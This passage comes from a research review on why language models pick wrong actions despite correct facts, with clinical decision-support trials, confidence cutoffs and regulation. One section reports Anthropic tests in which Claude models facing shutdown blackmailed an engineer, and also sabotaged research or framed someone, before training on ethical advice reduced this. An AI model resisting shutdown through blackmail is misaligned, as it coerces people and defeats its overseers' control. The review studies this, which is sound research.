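Counting errors therefore overstates the importance of those made after a correct reading. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in the cooking game, 80 of them with all the facts right. At the rates above, about 5 of those 80 would ruin the task, compared with 4 of the other 20.

Scoring also matters more as models improve. Suppose a test's reference answers wrongly exclude a good action that models choose in 5 of every 100 cases. A model with 30 recorded errors per 100 cases has then made 25 real ones, while a model with 8 has made only 3, so most of the second model's recorded errors come from the test. This may be why replays cleared so many of GPT-6.1's errors.

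### What written records leave out

One proposed explanation is that training data often records the action someone chose but not the alternatives. A hospital discharge letter typically names the disease and the treatment. It seldom lists the other treatments the doctor considered, why the doctor rejected them, or what would have happened if the patient had received one of them. A model trained on many such letters gets plenty of examples connecting symptoms with a disease, but few that compare the consequences of different actions.

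This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The hospital records in *ClinEnv* yielded 18,664 diagnoses and only 7,379 decisions about drugs and procedures. But *ClinEnv* counted every discharge diagnosis that the record supported, and only those treatment decisions that a senior doctor would make and that could be placed in time. The ratio therefore reflects these selection rules as much as the hospital records, and it is even weaker evidence about the text that models learn from.

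Training may also explain why different models make similar errors. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested leading models on tasks from the teaching of schoolchildren. The models behaved more like one another than like expert humans, and their behavior often conflicted with what helped students learn. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 percent of the error. Combining several models made the results worse, as one would expect if they shared the same faults. Hardy and Kim suggest that much of the problem comes from common pretraining, the first stage of training, in which models learn from large amounts of text. But developers also use similar methods in later training, which could produce shared errors too, and we can't tell from those errors what was missing from the text.

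The fast systems that Li and colleagues tested also tended to fail together. Sometimes a system got all the facts right but still chose a wrong action. Of these errors, 56 percent fell on states where at least half of the 14 systems failed this way, compared with an expected 16 percent if each system's errors had been spread randomly among similar states. At least six of the systems share a base model, Qwen3.8-27B, so shared training is an obvious explanation, but faulty reference answers could produce the same pattern.

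Software is a more favorable test of the idea, because code repositories preserve many mistakes along with their corrections. Jev and Gemma made no wrong choices in the coding states. That fits the explanation, but the models could choose from only a limited set of actions, and the questions may have been easy.

Missing knowledge about a field can't explain every result. Several fast models failed to apply a shop's numbered rules even though the prompt contained every rule and fact they needed. Models also repaired simulated organisms better than they diagnosed them, although the genes were invented and no training text could have described them.

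### Imitating someone who saw more

Even a complete record of decisions can mislead a model if the people who made them knew something the record omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. The record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

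In this record, every opened box contains the prize. A model that has learned the pattern picks either box half the time, as the expert did. Having picked one, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the real chance is one half. In the notation for actions introduced earlier,

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The first probability applies when the expert opens the box, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The second applies when the model chooses without that information. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistake a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. The mistake can be fixed by treating the model's actions as interventions, so that it learns from their effects but not from having chosen them. The problem disappears if the model's input includes everything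 the expert saw.

Here the model misjudges the situation because of its own choice, whereas the model in the earlier drug example misjudged the drug's effect because doctors gave the drug mainly to severe cases.

Doctors often know more than they record. Feng and colleagues mention informal impressions of frailty, the family's wishes and an intuitive sense of how ill the patient is. Suppose 20 of 100 patients look gravely ill, but nobody records this, and doctors give a strong antibiotic to exactly those 20. A model that imitates the records would give it to 20 patients at random, so on average it would treat only 4 of the gravely ill patients and miss the other 16. If the model then treated its own prescriptions as evidence of grave illness, it might send 16 patients who weren't gravely ill to intensive care.

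A test based on the doctors' decisions would not reliably identify the better model either. The imitator would match the doctors on 68 of the 100 patients, while a model that never prescribed the antibiotic would match them on 80 and leave every gravely ill patient untreated.

*ClinEnv* is not a good test for self-delusion, because after each stage it shows the model what the doctors did. The doctors' decisions are evidence of what they saw, so the model is right to learn from them. A direct test would ask a model how likely a diagnosis was before and after it chose a treatment, with no new information in between, and check whether the probability stayed the same, as it should.

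### Learning to experiment from records

Recorded behavior can still teach a model how to act if the record shows how the expert found things out. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents purely by imitation on systems of five linked variables, with links that changed between episodes. The expert first changed each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used what it had learned to maximize a chosen variable.

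In the training data, changing D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers tested the agents on systems where D had the strongest influence on E. The agents discovered this through their own experiments and earned nearly the best possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far. In another test, where only five of ten variables mattered, the agents learned to experiment on just the relevant ones, including in combinations they had never seen.

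This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert with the boxes had private knowledge, while the expert with the variables learned through experiments that the agents could see and copy. But the agents had to be able to run their own experiments, since watching the variables without changing any was not enough in a follow-up test.

That requirement fits the exceptions well. Agents could experiment on the simulated organisms and often repaired them without a correct diagnosis. A chatbot that has to answer a single message about chest pain cannot experiment. It can ask a question, but many tests forbid that or give no credit for it.

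Explanations also help. In a more complex visual task, Lampinen and colleagues found that agents trained with verbal explanations could learn the right lesson from data in which a misleading feature always accompanied the relevant one. They also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, could apply an experimentation strategy to new cases when its prompt included worked examples with explanations and reasoning.

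### Teaching a model to give advice

The best evidence that training data can change what models do comes from Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent about to be shut down learns that the engineer responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Some models wrote that using this information "could be considered blackmail" and then used it anyway, which is a case-level gap.

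*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a lack of relevant training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. The paper suggests that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on how AI characters behave in its pretraining text, including science fiction. One of the tests supports this idea, because misconduct was more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

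The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
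| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the model recommended what to do. Training on these examples changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself, even though they contained less than a twentieth as much text as the largest set of direct examples. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved results on those tests but not in separate audits, so such training could make a problem harder to detect without removing it.

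The revised advice may have taught the model better ethical judgment as well as a stronger connection between judgment and action, so this doesn't prove that the model already knew what was right and only needed to learn to act on it. Claude had revised all the advice in the training set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that revision, misconduct was still 19 percent.

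Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw some training carry over much better than other training. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and a limited set of scenarios, and they don't fully understand why their best methods worked. It isn't safe to assume that teaching a model to give good medical or legal advice will also make it a good agent in those fields.

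Other kinds of training narrowed simpler gaps. In the bandit tests, for example, a small model trained on a formula's choices learned to choose about as well as the formula.

### Combining facts, planning and weighing costs

Failure to combine facts seems the least permanent of the deeper limits. When models had to apply numbered rules to scattered facts, most of GPT-6.1's few errors were misreadings, and some fast models made almost no errors even without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the AgentCoMa results, written reasoning didn't always help, but those results come from older models.

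On ordinary agent tasks, difficulty combining facts accounts for only part of the gap. Li and colleagues gave four of the stronger fast models their own earlier answers to the factual questions. This corrected 25 to 34 percent of the wrong actions the models had chosen despite getting all the facts right, but it also made 2 to 4 percent of their correct choices wrong. Correct choices were about five times as common as those wrong actions, so for every 100 such actions, supplying the answers would fix 25 to 34 and cause roughly 10 to 20 new errors.

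Planning is harder to assess. On household tasks, Jev chose much better actions when told the next sub-goal, while GPT-6.1 needed almost no such help. Reasoning therefore seems to solve most short planning problems, but it has not solved longer ones. In *Incident-Arena*, more reasoning did not clearly help agents repair online services. Agents managing stock also made costly mistakes after identifying the right problem, although some of these may have been prediction errors.

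One part of weighing consequences is applying a threshold consistently, which improves with reasoning and capability. Small models contradicted their own probability estimates less often when they reasoned step by step, and the most capable models acted much as if they applied a fixed threshold.

The other part is choosing the right threshold, and more reasoning can't settle that if nobody has told the model how bad each error would be. In customer service, for example, GPT-6.1 was cautious and often replied to the customer when the reference action was to use a tool. But when the reference action was to reply, it was right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 64 percent for four other strong models. Whether that trade-off is a good one depends on the customer and the company.

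The table shows how well each explanation fits the main cases.

| Case | Scoring | Training data | Deeper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Strong: results vary with the format, and physicians disagree | Untested | Costs: many errors come from misplaced boundaries between urgency levels |
| Hospital drug choices | Strong: only one recorded decision earns full credit | Plausible: records leave out reasons and alternatives | Unclear |
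| Eye-care plans | Partial: omissions count heavily | Untested | Unclear: groups of models did better |
| Legal citations when no case fits | Weak: "none" is correct by design | Untested | Costs: one model set its threshold for "none" too high |
| Repair of online services | Partial: a gap remains when any working repair counts | Untested | Planning: one agent did better when it could undo repairs and retry |
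| Numbered rules | Weak: only one action is correct | Weak: the prompt contains every fact | Combining facts: rare in the best models |
| Household tasks | Partial: some "errors" were optimal | Untested | Planning: mainly in fast models |
| Stock management | Weak: the test measures costs directly | Untested | Planning, possibly through poor predictions |
| Bandit games | Partial: breaking the rule sometimes paid off | Strong: small models learned from examples and rewards | Weak: training helped even small models |
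| Misconduct in fictional dilemmas | Weak: blackmail is clearly wrong | Strong: training on advice nearly eliminated it | Unclear |

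## When to let a model decide

A hospital or company that wants to use a language model has to decide how much of the work to hand over. Suppose a woman with diabetes writes to her clinic that she is vomiting, very thirsty and short of breath. A model could take any of four roles.

| Role | What the model does | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the case | Notes that this may be diabetic ketoacidosis | The model notices the problem without a hint, in messages like the clinic's own, and seldom raises false alarms |
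| Listing options | Lists the emergency department, a ketone test at home and a call to a nurse | Several doctors find a good option on the list and nothing dangerous |
| Recommending one | Tells her to go to the emergency department now | The choice fits the stated cost of each error, and people who read it decide better than people who don't |
| Acting | Calls an ambulance or changes her insulin dose | Complete runs end well, and someone can stop or undo the actions that turn out to be wrong |

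A high recognition score supports only the first role, and only if the test cases resemble real ones. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best model's accuracy ranged from 25 to 97.8 percent across studies, and no study used a model to diagnose patients during their care.

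Listing options is easier than choosing among them. The cancer-care models that named every treatment a guideline allowed and then asked for more information might have done well if their role had been only to list options. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* points out that the right recommendation may be to watch and wait, and a test with one question per case can't measure how well a model handles the follow-up.

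### Members of the public with chatbots

A recommendation also has to work for the person who receives it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

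| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

Both figures for the models alone cover the same ten scenarios, so the models must have named a correct condition but chosen the wrong level of care at least 38 percent of the time. The scoring probably widened this gap between recognition and action, because a model could list several conditions but had to pick one level of care.

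The order reversed for people using the chatbots, who chose the right care more often than they named a relevant condition. They did no better than the control group on either task. Users often left out details the model needed and did not always accept the conditions it suggested. The models' recognition score was therefore an especially poor guide to how well people would do when using them. Newer models may ask better questions, but only another trial with people could show whether that helps.

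How a reply presents its advice also matters. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice to patients, describes a reply to a dizzy user that contained relevant medical information but put the one step the user needed to take next at the end. It also cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

### Doctors with a model's advice

Doctors are better placed to judge a recommendation. In a trial that is now mainly of historical interest, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 2024) gave 92 American doctors up to five difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Expert panels had written scoring guides that gave points for any reasonable answer.

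| Average score | Doctors without GPT-4 | Doctors with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 35.7% | 43.0% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 45.8% | 56.8% |
| Management decisions | 33.4% | 40.5% |

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent overall, about the same as the doctors who used it. Doctors without GPT-4 also scored lower on management than on diagnosis, so this kind of gap is not unique to models. The scoring did not penalize wrong answers, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have earned more points.

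In an earlier trial with 50 doctors, GPT-4 barely changed diagnostic scores (76 percent with it and 74 percent without), although the model alone scored 92 percent, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The two trials differed in their tasks, scoring and available information, according to another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, so their results may not mean that models help doctors more with management than with diagnosis.

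Better evidence comes from real patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

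*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Doctors who did not know which group a visit came from rated a sample of the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. By a rough calculation, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

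The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error in diagnosis (kappa 0.23) or treatment (0.22). The similar scores are some evidence against the idea that doctors agree much more about diagnoses than about treatments, though the raters were judging a colleague's notes and not choosing a diagnosis or treatment themselves.

Fewer errors in the notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

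In a later, larger test of patient outcomes in the same network, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis, occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, but plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

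In the same trial, experts judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate, by nearly the same margin for both. The tool therefore seems to have improved the decisions experts rated, without a detectable benefit to patients. With so few failures in either group, the trial was large enough to detect only a drop in failures of close to half.

Sometimes it is enough for a system to describe a patient's condition without choosing the response. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a randomized trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI system (not a language model) read electrocardiograms and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. The doctors decided how to respond. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group.

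### Rules, cutoffs and approvals

Ordinary code can apply explicit rules after a model reads the case, as in the test with a shop's numbered rules. But code can't correct a fact the model has misread, and few medical or legal decisions come with a complete set of rules.

Code can also apply a threshold to a model's probability. In their study of emergency triage, Yamin and colleagues asked models for a recommendation and, separately, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care. The models gave emergencies a higher probability than other cases 95 to 99 percent of the time, although all the emergencies were variants of only four vignettes. With borderline and textbook cases included, the figure was 88 to 94 percent.

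ChatGPT Health sent about 10 percent of the patients without an emergency to the emergency department. A threshold on the probabilities from GPT-5-mini, its underlying model, would have caught more emergencies with the same number of false alarms.

Another method is to state in the prompt how bad each kind of error is. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies, with no more false alarms. But with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to such instructions, and the Claude models adjusted less than instructed.

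A confidence cutoff determines which cases the model handles alone. Suppose a clinic's model answers 1,000 messages, and a nurse who always finds the right answer can check any of them before it goes out. A check costs 1 unit, and sending a wrong answer costs 20. Sending an answer unchecked costs 20 × (1 − confidence) on average, which is less than the cost of a check when confidence is above 95 percent.

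| Stated confidence | Messages | Wrong answers if well calibrated | Wrong answers if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 9 |
| 96% | 300 | 12 | 36 |
| 80% | 400 | 80 | 140 |

With a 95 percent cutoff, 600 answers go out unchecked and the nurse checks 400. If the model is well calibrated, 15 wrong answers go out and the total cost is 15 × 20 + 400 = 700, compared with 1,000 for checking everything. If the model is overconfident, 45 wrong answers go out and the total is 1,300, so the clinic would have done better to check everything. The stated confidence is the same in both cases, so the clinic can't use it to tell them apart.

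The clinic can fix this by checking a sample of answers and comparing stated confidence with actual accuracy. If it then lets only the 99 percent group through, the cost falls to 9 × 20 + 700 = 880. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated, and they recommend using locally reviewed cases like these to set the threshold.

The repair works only as long as the model makes fewer errors when its confidence is higher. If the 45 wrong answers were spread evenly over the 600 messages, each unchecked answer would cost 1.5 units on average, and checking everything would cost less. The clinic also has to repeat the exercise when the model or the mix of patients changes. It needs a fair number of cases, because even 60 checked answers with no errors only just rule out an error rate above 5 percent.

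Doubtful cases can go to a slower model instead of a person. GPT-6.1 cost about 73 times as much as the fast system Jev. If Jev handled every case first and passed a fifth of them to GPT-6.1, the average cost would be about 16 times that of Jev alone, still far less than using GPT-6.1 for everything. But Jev's confidence could not be used to spot its errors when a summary was out of date, so passing on only low-confidence cases would have missed those errors. A slower model may also answer too late. Penda judged speed more important than the advantages of a reasoning model, because clinicians had to see a warning before explaining the plan to the patient.

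Any cutoff is hard to justify for actions that no one can undo. If a wrong action is 1,000 times as bad as stopping to check, the model should act alone only when it is at least 99.9 percent likely to be right, and showing that would take about 3,000 cases without an error. It is simpler to require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting records or giving a drug, and to let the model take reversible steps on its own. Someone still has to work out in advance which actions are irreversible, and this can depend on the situation. For example, restarting a server may lose orders at noon but is harmless at night.

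### What reviewers catch and miss

All these arrangements rely on people to correct the model, but clinicians at the Kenyan clinics did not always appear to do so. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024, when clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version of AI Consult. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 of them. Clinicians did not act on it in 48 of these cases, but they appeared to adopt it fully in 25 and partly in 42.

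When the advice was harmful, the clinicians adopted at least some of it 58 percent of the time, although they changed their notes in only 38 percent of all consultations. This doesn't suggest they were good at telling harmful advice from sound advice. The comparison is rough, because some of the harmful responses left out an important diagnosis, and a clinician can't visibly reject an omission. The reviewers found no patient who came to harm as a result.

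In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients. With AI suggestions, the doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.3 percent without them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 percent if they couldn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it is large enough to take seriously.

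Doctors do not always defer, though. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its reports from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the reports, but the result would look the same if they had ignored them.

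Reviewers can also reject good advice. In the trial of patient outcomes, experts rated 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72 percent.

More warnings would not necessarily help, because people stop reading them. During testing, Penda found that AI Consult gave too many red warnings about missing details in patients' histories, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In the earlier study, clinicians at first left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who never saw them. After Penda made the tool more reliable, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with others, the share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent.

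Caution by the model also has drawbacks. In Yamin and colleagues' test, the stronger models caught 94 to 100 percent of emergencies but also sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients to the emergency department. If 1 caller in 100 has an emergency, that means about 12 to 28 needless visits for each real emergency. Those patients lose time and money, and they can delay care for people who are seriously ill.

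### American and European rules

American law regulates software that advises clinicians less strictly than software that advises patients. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it supports a health professional, does not analyze medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on them. Software that advises patients about treatment, or treats them without a clinician, does not qualify. The Kenyan results show that giving clinicians the ability to check advice does not ensure that they check it well.

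The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, even if a doctor makes the final decision. Such software generally needs an outside assessment before sale, with stricter requirements where a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act classifies systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee and override them, but those duties do not apply yet. Because American and European device rules depend heavily on the maker's intended purpose, a general chatbot may fall outside them even when people ask it the same medical questions.
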